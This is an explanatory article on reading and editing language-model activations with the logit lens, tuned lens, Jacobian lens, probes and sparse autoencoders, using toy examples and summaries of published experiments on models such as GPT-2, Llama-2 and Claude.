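# Reading and editing the activations of language models with the logit lens, tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders

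## What it means to encode an activation into features and decode it back

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In between, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Training produces these numbers, and they come without labels. Interpretability research tries to find out what they stand for, and several of its tools use an encoder to turn an activation into quantities that a person can read, which researchers call features. The logit lens and the tuned lens give a score to each word in the model's vocabulary, a probe gives a prediction about one concept chosen in advance, and a sparse autoencoder gives the strengths of thousands of patterns learned from data. The same tools can also use a decoder to turn features back into an activation, so someone can change a feature, decode the result, and let the model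 continue its computation from there.

### From tokens to logits

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector of length d for each input token and passes it through a stack of layers. In the largest GPT-2, d is 1,600 and there are 48 layers. Nearly all language models today share this basic design, called the transformer.

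A transformer layer has two parts. The attention block brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each block adds its output to what was there:

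x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. An activation x is the value of this vector at one layer and one position. Because each block adds to the stream, if someone edits it by adding a vector at layer 10, that vector stays in the sum for all later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

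After the last layer, the model normalises the vector. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The newer RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's logit, a raw score. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

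A toy model will help throughout. Let d be 2, let the activation be x = (2, 1), and let the vocabulary have three tokens, A, B and C, whose rows in W_U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If we ignore normalisation, the logits are 2 for A, 1 for B and 2 + 1 = 3 for C. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 24, 9 and 67 percent.

### Why the raw coordinates are hard to read

There is little reason to expect any single coordinate of x, an activation in the residual stream, to have a meaning of its own. If we rotate the toy activation by a quarter turn, (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). If we rotate the three rows of W_U with it, to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), the logits are still 2, 1 and 3, even though every coordinate of the activation has changed. The same holds, in theory, for a full transformer if we rotate everything that reads from or writes to the stream. In practice, the coordinates are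 not quite arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that trained models favour some of them, and provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimizer, the standard training algorithm, which normalises its updates separately for each dimension.

Inside an MLP, by contrast, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate (each neuron) separately, so a rotation would change the result. A single neuron could in principle carry a single concept, but many do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. So neither the stream nor the neurons provide a ready-made list of readable units, and one has to look elsewhere.

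### Concepts as directions

Most of the tools treat concepts as directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each concept corresponds to such a direction, given by a vector φ with d components. Under this hypothesis, the dot product of φ with an activation x measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of φ to x strengthens it. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of these directions. The vector used in the dot product is the reading direction, and the vector added to x is the writing direction. The simplest form of the hypothesis uses the same vector for both, but one vector may not work well for both.

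In the toy model, the reading direction for token C is its row (1, 1), and the reading is 3. Adding (1, 1) to x gives (3, 2), which raises C's score to 5. It also raises A's score to 3 and B's to 2, because C's direction overlaps with theirs. Some overlap is unavoidable because the vocabulary has three tokens and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles.

The second hypothesis, superposition, is that real models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the resulting crosstalk "interference". It stays tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. In the extreme case, two concepts share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. A decoder can read 0.8 as the first concept and −0.8 as the second. This rule fails only when both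 are active together, which is rare if each is rare. The rule is nonlinear because, for each concept, it sets values of the wrong sign to zero. Shi and colleagues report that such a decoder recovers both concepts almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variation unexplained.

Linear readout works much better with more dimensions. The required width grows with nearly the square of the number of concepts active at once, but only with the logarithm of the number stored. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) likewise proves that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons when they are stored and read linearly. The obstacle to a very large set of features is therefore finding their directions, not fitting them into the layer.

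Researchers dispute both hypotheses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects concepts that have other shapes. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes much apparent superposition to neurons that respond to a word's form regardless of its meaning.

The tools only require many useful concepts to be approximately directions, and the architecture gives some reason to expect this. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that the unembedding matrix and the part of attention that carries content between positions are matrix multiplications, which can only pick out information that sits in the same direction or subspace in every context. To test the idea, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the usual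 linear output with a small nonlinear network. In one run, the model learned an unusual solution, and the nonlinear output was right about 95 percent of the time, while a linear readout of the same activations was right about 20 percent of the time. In other runs, the model learned the familiar circular arrangement of numbers, and the linear readout worked too. This supports the claim that linear outputs lead models to store information linearly, though only on one small task. The paper's theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that a concept can be read linearly and deduces where the concept must then lie.

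A linear probe's accuracy also depends on which concept one looks for. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The first experimenters trained linear probes to tell black discs from white ones, and these reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 percent by the fourth of seven layers, so the board had been linearly readable all along.

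### Encode, edit, decode

The four methods grew up separately and report their results in different currencies: token scores, class probabilities, strengths of learned patterns. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, put them into one scheme. It has three steps, after which the model runs on with x′ in place of x:

1. Encode: z = f(x), where z is the list of features.
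2. Edit: change one or more entries of z to get z′.
3. Decode: x′ = g(z′), where g undoes f as nearly as possible.

For all four methods the encoder has the form f(x) = σ(Dx). The rows of D are the reading directions, so Dx is the list of their dot products with x, and σ is a simple function, often the identity. For the logit lens, D is W_U. In the toy model, encoding (2, 1) gives z = (2, 1, 3). Decoding z unchanged is easy because its first two entries are the activation. But suppose we raise token C's score, setting z′ = (2, 1, 5). No activation has these scores, because C's score is always the sum of the other two. The decoder can only return an activation whose scores are close to z′, and each method needs its own way of finding one.

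Decoding is useful because reading a feature from an activation does not show that the model uses it. The literature often conflates the claim that a concept is readable from an activation with the claim that the later layers rely on it to produce the output, but Lee and colleagues separate the two. A probe can establish the first claim, but the second requires an intervention. If a feature stands for references to Paris, then raising its value and decoding the result back into an activation should make the model write about Paris more often. If nothing changes, the label may be wrong, or the model may not use that information.

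The other reason to decode features is to control the model. Someone who finds a feature for flattery or for a dangerous topic usually wants to turn it down, which requires converting the edited features back into an activation the model can compute with. Bhalla and colleagues borrow the phrase "predict/control discrepancy" for the recurring problem that the features which best predict a behaviour are often not those which best change it. Detecting this discrepancy requires a decoder as well as an encoder.

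A decoder also makes the methods comparable. Token scores and autoencoder features have unrelated scales, but editing either one changes x to x′, so edits can be compared by the length of that change relative to the length of x. A decoder also lets one check the features before editing anything, by encoding x, decoding the unchanged features and measuring how far the result lies from x. This distance, called the reconstruction error, measures how much of the activation the features miss. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the four methods on simple topics such as coffee or chess, edits through the two lenses generally did best, though prompting the model did better still.

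### Four feature spaces compared

| Method | What one feature is | How many | Comes labelled? | Data and training | Comes with a decoder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The score of one vocabulary token | One per token (50,257 for GPT-2) | Yes, by the token | None | No, but one can derive it from W_U |
| Tuned lens | The score of one token, after a correction for the layer | One per token | Yes, by the token | Unlabelled text; one affine map per layer | No, but one can derive it from W_U and the map |
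| Probe | The output of a classifier for a chosen concept | One per concept | Yes, by whoever chose the concept | Labelled examples; one small classifier | No; edits add a vector to x directly |
| Sparse autoencoder | The strength of one learned direction | About 16,000 to 65,000 for small models, up to 16 million for large ones | No | A very large set of activations; heavy computation | Yes, trained together with the encoder |

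Only the logit lens works without training data, because the model's own training has already produced W_U. The tuned lens needs text but no labels, because training fits each layer's map so that its prediction matches the model's final output, according to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software. Sparse autoencoders also need no labels for training, but a person or another language model has to name their features afterwards, which none of the other three methods requires.

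The lenses and sparse autoencoders both produce far more features than the activation has dimensions. The lenses compute GPT-2's 50,257 token scores from 1,600 numbers, so most of the scores are fixed once the rest are known, as C's score was in the toy model. In a sparse autoencoder, nearly all features are zero on any given token, and the few that remain serve as a short description of the activation. A probe gives one number and doesn't measure the rest of the activation. The lenses are limited to concepts that have a token, which include "coffee" but not a plan to mislead the user.

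### Where the scheme simplifies

The formula Dx leaves out the final normalisation, which the real model applies before W_U. On the toy activation, RMSNorm divides (2, 1) by about 1.58, so the logits shrink to roughly 1.3, 0.6 and 1.9. Their order stays the same, but the probabilities become more even. LayerNorm changes the order, because it turns (2, 1) into (1, −1) and the scores become 1, −1 and 0, which puts A ahead of C. This effect is exaggerated in the toy example, where subtracting the mean removes one dimension out of two, compared with one out of 1,600 in GPT-2. Barez and colleagues note that for a fixed input one can fold nearly all of the normalisation into the neighbouring matrices, leaving only an overall scaling. But an edit changes the input and therefore the scaling. And because (4, 2) and (2, 1) are identical after RMSNorm, a decoder cannot recover the original activation's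 length from scores computed after that step.

Bhalla and colleagues write the decoder as if it were the inverse of D. A matrix with more rows than columns has no true inverse, so they use a substitute inverse for the lenses and a second, learned matrix for sparse autoencoders. They also caution that x′ may not resemble any activation the model produces on its own, in which case odd output may reflect the unusual input more than the meaning of the feature.

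A single probe fits the scheme least well. If its reading direction is (1, 0), its reading on the toy activation is 2, but (2, −5) and (2, 100) give the same reading, so a decoder cannot recover the original activation from the reading alone. Bhalla and colleagues therefore skip the decoding for probes and compute x′ = x + αv, where v is the probe's weight vector and α sets the strength of the edit. This keeps everything the probe did not measure, because the edit is added to the original activation.

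## Reading an activation with the model's own vocabulary: the logit lens

A language model normally turns only its last activation into token scores. The logit lens applies the same final step to activations from earlier layers, to find out which tokens they favour. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the activation x at one layer and one token position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to x.
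3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits.
4. Rank the tokens by score, or turn the scores into probabilities with softmax.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions, and print the top tokens in a grid with one row per layer and one column per position.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula:

lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(x))

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that at an earlier layer, it gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. Suppose the toy activation (2, 1) comes from a middle layer and the later layers add (1, −3). Ignoring normalisation, the lens ranks token C first, with a score of 3. But the final activation is (3, −2), which gives tokens A, B and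 C scores of 3, −2 and 1, so the model ranks A first.

### One column of a grid

Bau (2026), in *Neural Mechanics Week 1*, a set of lecture slides, applies the lens to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31. The prompt is "Miles Davis plays the". The column for the last word has these top tokens:

| Layer | Top token |
|---|---|
| 31 (last) | trumpet |
| 30 | horn |
| 23 to 29 | Miles |

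"Horn" looks like an early guess at "trumpet", and its probability is low. "Miles" is harder to explain as a guess, because nobody would continue the sentence that way. It is the subject of the sentence, and it ranks first several layers before the answer does. So a cell in the grid may hold either a provisional guess about the next word or something the model has retrieved on the way to that guess.

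### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The method got its name from *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist (2020). A commenter later noted that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. The post applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and the layers after those gave better guesses. After "model with 175", for example, where the true next word was "billion", some layers favoured "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. By the middle layers, the final prediction usually ranked near the top already, and the later layers mostly reordered the leading candidates.

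The input token seemed to disappear almost immediately. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and score output tokens, so decoding the first vector returns roughly the input token. One layer later, the decoded distribution already resembled the final output, 47 layers later, more than it resembled the input.

An addendum to the post softened this claim. The author had measured the change with KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and gives different results depending on the direction of comparison. The jump was much smaller when measured from the input instead of the output. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly near the top of a vocabulary of 50,257.

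Some input tokens stayed highly ranked through the layers better than others. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, "plasma" kept an unusually high rank through the layers at its first occurrence. At the second, where the model had to predict it, it reached the top only in the last few layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them, but noted as a counterexample that the pieces of "GPT" were just as new to the text and did not stay nearly as highly ranked.

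### Why intermediate activations make sense at all

Training rewards only the final output, so the middle layers don't have to use the same coordinates as W_U. One layer of the toy model could rotate (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and a later layer could rotate it back. The output would be the same, but between the two layers the lens would give scores of −1, 2 and 1, ranking B first instead of C.

The residual stream makes such rotations unlikely because a block that adds nothing leaves the vector in its old coordinates, so the model would have to learn any rotation. nostalgebraist gives weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights that training usually includes, as a second reason. One change of size 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two changes of size 1 add only 2 in total, so training favours many small steps towards the output over a few large ones.

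Belrose and colleagues tested this picture on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. They compared each layer's update with the gradient, the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest. In every layer, the update pointed at least slightly against the gradient 95 percent of the time or more, so the layers tend to improve the prediction step by step. The alignment was weak, with a cosine never beyond 0.05 in size, though this is far more than chance would produce in vectors that long. Most of each update therefore goes in directions that have no first-order effect on the error. Belrose and colleagues also removed one layer at a time, and only removing the first did serious damage. This fits the abrupt change after GPT-2's first layer, since the first layer seems to set up coordinates that the later layers roughly share.

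### Choices in applying the lens

Researchers differ on whether to normalise the activation and which steps to include. nostalgebraist normalised each activation but left out the learned scale and shift that follow. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) multiplies the raw activation by W_U and cites the original post for this method, although the post's plots used normalised activations. Dividing the whole activation by one number, as RMSNorm did in the earlier toy example, changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The learned scale can also change the ranking, because it multiplies each coordinate by its own number. If it tripled the second coordinate of (2, 1), B would rank above A. Matching the last row of the grid to the model's output requires the full normalisation.

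The logit lens can also decode activations inside a layer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland. The top token was "Poland" after layer 18 and was still "Poland" after the attention block in layer 19. The MLP in layer 19 then changed it to "Warsaw". Decoding only at the end of each layer would have shown that the change happened in layer 19, but not which block made it.

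They then checked that the change was more than an effect of the lens. They took the vector that the MLP had added and used it to replace the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a meaningless repeated pattern, "table mug free China". "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across countries, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third on average, and ranked first in 21.3 percent of cases. The vector thus encodes something like "replace a country with its capital", though it often fails to take effect.

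A related technique, direct logit attribution, decodes a single block's contribution to the activation. This works because multiplication by W_U is linear. If the activation (2, 1) is the sum of (2, 0) from earlier layers and (0, 1) from an MLP, the scores of these two contributions, (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), add up to the full activation's scores, (2, 1, 3). With normalisation, each contribution must be scaled by the same factor as the full activation.

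Finally, logit lens results can be reported as ranks or probabilities. Ranks can show that a token has risen from 20,000th place to tenth while its probability is still negligible. Merullo and colleagues plot the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token and 0.1 for the tenth, making it easy to see where the capital overtakes the country. But even a nearly flat distribution has a top token, so a grid of top tokens without probabilities looks more informative than it is.

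### Where it fails

This problem is clearest in early layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the lens's output had an entropy of about 14 bits in the first half of Llama-2's layers, compared with about 15 if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. The lens still prints a word in each of those cells, but the word is close to arbitrary.

In some models, the logit lens fails through many more layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions before layer 21. An earlier fix by nostalgebraist, which runs the activation through the model's last layer before decoding, helped only partly. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. So the input doesn't disappear as quickly in every transformer as it does in GPT-2, and a readable word in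 the grid may be the input token rather than a prediction.

Bias is harder to notice, because the output can look reasonable. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. The two averages could agree even if early layers contained less information, but in GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. In a grid, this bias appears as the same tokens ranking high on unrelated texts. It also undermines the common description of the rows as a belief that the model updates, since a rational belief should not move in a predictable direction.

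One cause is that the lens ignores what the later layers add, which may be much the same vector every time. Another is that the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer. A learned correction for each layer, such as the tuned lens, addresses both.

A lens corrected in this way still ranks only single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model has to identify the object as a black hole. A corrected lens at layer 24 ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the directions of "black" and "hole" does not solve the problem, because "hole black" has the same average.

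To measure the loss, they split 500 ordinary words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and tried to identify each whole word's direction using the directions of its pieces. Across five models, the first piece alone identified the right word in 29 to 58 percent of cases, and the average of both pieces did so in 23 to 67 percent. Context can make up for some of the loss. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the intended concept in 89.9 percent of cases. But a person reading the grid does not know beforehand which token is correct.

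A token may also be too ambiguous for the question at hand. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) uses the lens to study Japanese reasoning. The lens can separate English from non-English tokens, but not Japanese from Chinese, because the two languages share many characters. Some information also barely affects token scores at any given layer. Kongmanee (2025) notes in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* that a poor result from the lens does not show that an answer is absent from the activation.

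### Do multilingual models pass through English?

The best-known finding made with the logit lens concerns Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. Wendler and colleagues gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. They used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that the lens could track both versions directly. They also tested translation from German and Russian, and used three sizes of the model.

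In the first half of the layers, neither the English word ("flower") nor its Chinese equivalent had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 of 80. One rival explanation, given in the course notes for Northeastern University's *Week 1*, is that W_U has a general bias towards English tokens. Such a bias would not by itself pick out the correct English word, but it could favour that word over the Chinese one once the activation represents the concept of a flower.

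Wendler and colleagues interpret their result in a similar way. They measured how well the activations align with the rows of W_U, on a scale where a typical token's own row scores 100 percent. The figure stayed around 20 percent until layer 70, then rose to 30 percent as Chinese replaced English. Because the activations aligned only weakly with token rows during the English phase, they concluded that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than with English itself.

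Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, draw the stronger conclusion. They had four newer models write freely in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual of the four, and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual. English equivalents appeared often for nouns and verbs, but seldom for grammatical words in Aya and Llama-3.1. They also steered the models towards chosen topics by adding vectors to the activations, and vectors made from English sentences worked better than those made from sentences in the output language. This adds evidence from intervention to the evidence from the lens, but we would expect the same result if the models' concepts were only biased towards English.

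*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) finds a similar phase with a different measure, the total probability of English function words. In translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, this probability rose from about 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. Experiments that copied activations between runs mostly matched the lens results on where the change begins. Some of the English in the middle layers may come from the source text, because these prompts start from English. The French-to-Chinese prompts avoid this problem.

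*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. In the controlled translation task, English was strong in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, a model with more balanced training data. On open-ended questions, the researchers also classified the same activations by which language's typical activations they were closest to. This method gave much less weight to English than the logit lens did, especially between the middle and the last quarter of the layers. There is no independent record of which language an activation is "in", so the comparison can't show which method is right. The amount of English found depends on both the readout and the model, and the plain logit lens tends to show the most.

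## Correcting the vocabulary readout for each layer: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens correct the logit lens by transforming the activation before decoding it, with a separate transformation for each layer. The tuned lens, from 2023, trains the transformation to predict the model's output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from July 2026, computes it by averaging the model's derivatives. Both score every token, but they often rank different tokens first, because the word a model is about to produce may not be the concept it is using at that moment.

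### The tuned lens

The tuned lens multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a vector, which together make an affine map, and then applies the logit lens:

tuned lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(Ax + b))

Each layer has its own d × d matrix A and its own vector b of length d. The vector b represents what the later layers add on average, and A corrects for the change of coordinates. In the earlier toy example, the later layers added (1, −3) to (2, 1), and the logit lens wrongly ranked token C above token A. If the later layers add (1, −3) on every text, setting b to (1, −3) and the matrix A to the identity matrix I, which leaves the vector unchanged, gives (3, −2) and the right token.

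Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens, found evidence that the coordinates drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, they compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates of the activations vary together. The matrices were less similar the farther apart the layers were.

To train the lens, they froze the model and adjusted A and b to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large amount of text:

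KL(final prediction ‖ tuned lens(x))

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the true next word, so learning facts that the model has not learned would not reduce its loss. Training starts from A = I and runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, a total of about 66 million tokens. For the largest GPT-2, each A has 2.56 million numbers, compared with 80 million for a new unembedding matrix. Belrose and colleagues also tried training new unembedding matrices, which took longer and often gave worse predictions.

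"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the tuned lens with the logit lens by perplexity, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the words that actually follow. On the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout. It was also much less biased on GPT-Neo-2.7B. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. Its KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

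Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses. They searched for the directions with the most influence on the lens's output and ablated them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too. The tuned lens was clearly better than the logit lens at predicting the model's final output from earlier layers, but this doesn't show that it describes the activations at those layers better. Doubts about whether it does led to the J-lens.

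### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe an activation by what it does to the model's outputs. Let x be the activation at one layer and at position t. Let y be the final-layer vector at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. If we add a small vector δ to x, then y changes by approximately

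(∂y/∂x) δ

The Jacobian ∂y/∂x is a d × d matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of y changes as coordinate j of x increases. The matrix gives a first-order approximation of how y changes with x, which holds only for small changes in x.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to put a concept into words, and the particular use it makes of that concept in this text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average:

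J = average of ∂y/∂x over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards

J-lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(Jx))

With J = I, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. J would be the identity if the later layers added nothing, because y would then equal x. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds that the two lenses always agree at the last layer, where J is the identity.

In the toy model, J corrects for a rotation by the later layers but not for a constant they add. Suppose a middle layer holds (−1, 2) and the later layers rotate it back to (2, 1). Then J is that rotation, and the J-lens gives the right scores. If the later layers instead add (1, −3) on every text, the derivative of this constant is zero and J is the identity. The J-lens then ranks C first, as the logit lens does, even though the model will answer A. The J-lens has no counterpart to the tuned lens's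 b, so it leaves out everything that the later layers would add regardless of x.

Because the average includes later positions, a token can rank high without being a candidate for the next word. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. It switched to "edly", the next fragment, only in the last few layers.

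*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens produced filler words such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, then "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21, and the spider concept ranked first from layer 22 to 24 before "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

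Gurnee and colleagues refer in their paper's title to global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain, but they take no position on whether language models have experiences.

### Computing J, and what it costs

The published pseudocode comes down to five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate i of the final-layer vector, place a gradient of 1 on it at every position, and backpropagate to all earlier layers.
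3. At each layer, average the resulting gradients over positions. This gives row i of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
4. Repeat for all d coordinates.
5. Repeat for all prompts and average the matrices.

Backpropagation computes derivatives from the output backwards, so a single pass covers every layer. Because step 2 places a gradient on every position, the result at position t is a sum over t and all later positions. Earlier positions contribute nothing, because attention lets a position affect only itself and later ones. Step 3 divides by the number of positions instead of the number of pairs of positions. For texts of 128 tokens, this makes J too large by a factor of 64.5, but the normalisation inside the lens removes this factor.

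Step 4 takes the most computation. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600 coordinates, so each sequence needs 1,600 backward passes, which can be run in batches. Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens by default, which would mean 1.6 million passes for that model. When they varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000, however, about 10 were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more brought only modest improvements. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used the full 1,000 on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 64 layers, and needed about three hours on no more than three Nvidia B200 processors. After that, reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

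Gurnee and colleagues tried many variations, such as holding the attention pattern fixed or taking the median instead of the mean, and the results were fairly consistent. Stopping at the second-to-last layer helped slightly, because the last layer is specialised for adjusting the next-token prediction and sometimes adds noise. Leaving out the first few positions of each text made no meaningful difference on Claude. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, reports that leaving out the first 32 positions on GPT-2 small improved the correct token's median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. This setting is therefore worth testing when fitting a lens to a new model.

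### Why a regression and an averaged derivative differ

The tuned lens uses regression to find the map that best predicts the model's output from an activation. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) instead uses an averaged derivative, which measures how later states respond when the activation changes slightly and everything else stays fixed, so it shows which outputs the activation itself promotes.

A version of the toy model illustrates the difference. Let token A stand for "spider" and token B for "eight", and ignore token C. Suppose the later layers add 5 to the second coordinate whenever the first is above 1, and that on real text the first coordinate is always close to 0 or 2. The later layers turn the activation (2, 1) into (2, 6), so the model answers "eight".

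The second coordinate gains 5 as the first goes from 0 to 2, so a regression gives a slope of 2.5. It maps (2, 1) to (2, 1 + 2.5 × 2), which is (2, 6), and ranks "eight" first, a perfect prediction. But a small change to the first coordinate, from 2 to 2.01 or from 0 to 0.01, doesn't change what the later layers add, so the averaged derivative is the identity. The J-lens therefore leaves (2, 1) unchanged. It ranks "spider" first, with a score of 2 against 1, at a layer where the model has computed the animal but not yet its number of legs.

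Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work, similarly explains in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that a tiny change does not set off the further processing that a large one would. The final state also depends on activations at other positions, and a regression can wrongly attribute their effects to x when they are correlated with something in x. The derivative avoids this by holding the other positions fixed.

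In one special case the two approaches coincide. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write f(x) for the average of the final-layer vectors from the current position onwards, treated as a function of x. If x has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the slope of the best least-squares fit is

W = Cov(f(x), x) Σ⁻¹

Integration by parts gives another expression for the averaged derivative. With s(x) for the gradient of the logarithm of x's probability density,

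E[∂f/∂x] = −E[f(x) s(x)ᵀ]

For a Gaussian distribution, s(x) is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ). Substituting this gives E[f(x)(x − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹, which is W, so for Gaussian activations the averaged Jacobian equals the regression slope. This result does not apply to the spider example because its first coordinate is always near 0 or 2. If that coordinate followed a Gaussian centred on 1, a few activations would fall right at the threshold, where the derivative is enormous, and would raise the average to the regression slope.

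Yan and colleagues measured two sources of error on Qwen3-8B: real activations are not Gaussian, and a linear map is being fitted to a nonlinear function. Both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. They offer this as the reason the J-lens works poorly in early layers.

The theorem does not show that the J-lens is a tuned lens, even for Gaussian activations. It assumes that later states depend on only one activation, which leaves out the other positions. It also concerns least squares over present and future states, whereas Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens by minimising the KL divergence of the next-token prediction.

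### Lens against lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude models in four ways:

| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a known intermediate concept | Second | Worst | Best |
| Change in output when the concept's direction is removed (multi-step questions) | About half the J-lens's | About half the J-lens's | Largest |
| Changing the answer by swapping concepts | Less often | Less often | Most often |
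| Agreement with the model's next-token prediction | Second at most layers | Best | Worst |

For the first test, they wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's next token. The sets covered multi-step factual questions, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. Each concept was a single token, and the researchers chose the position at which to look for it. A concept counted as found at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first at some layer.

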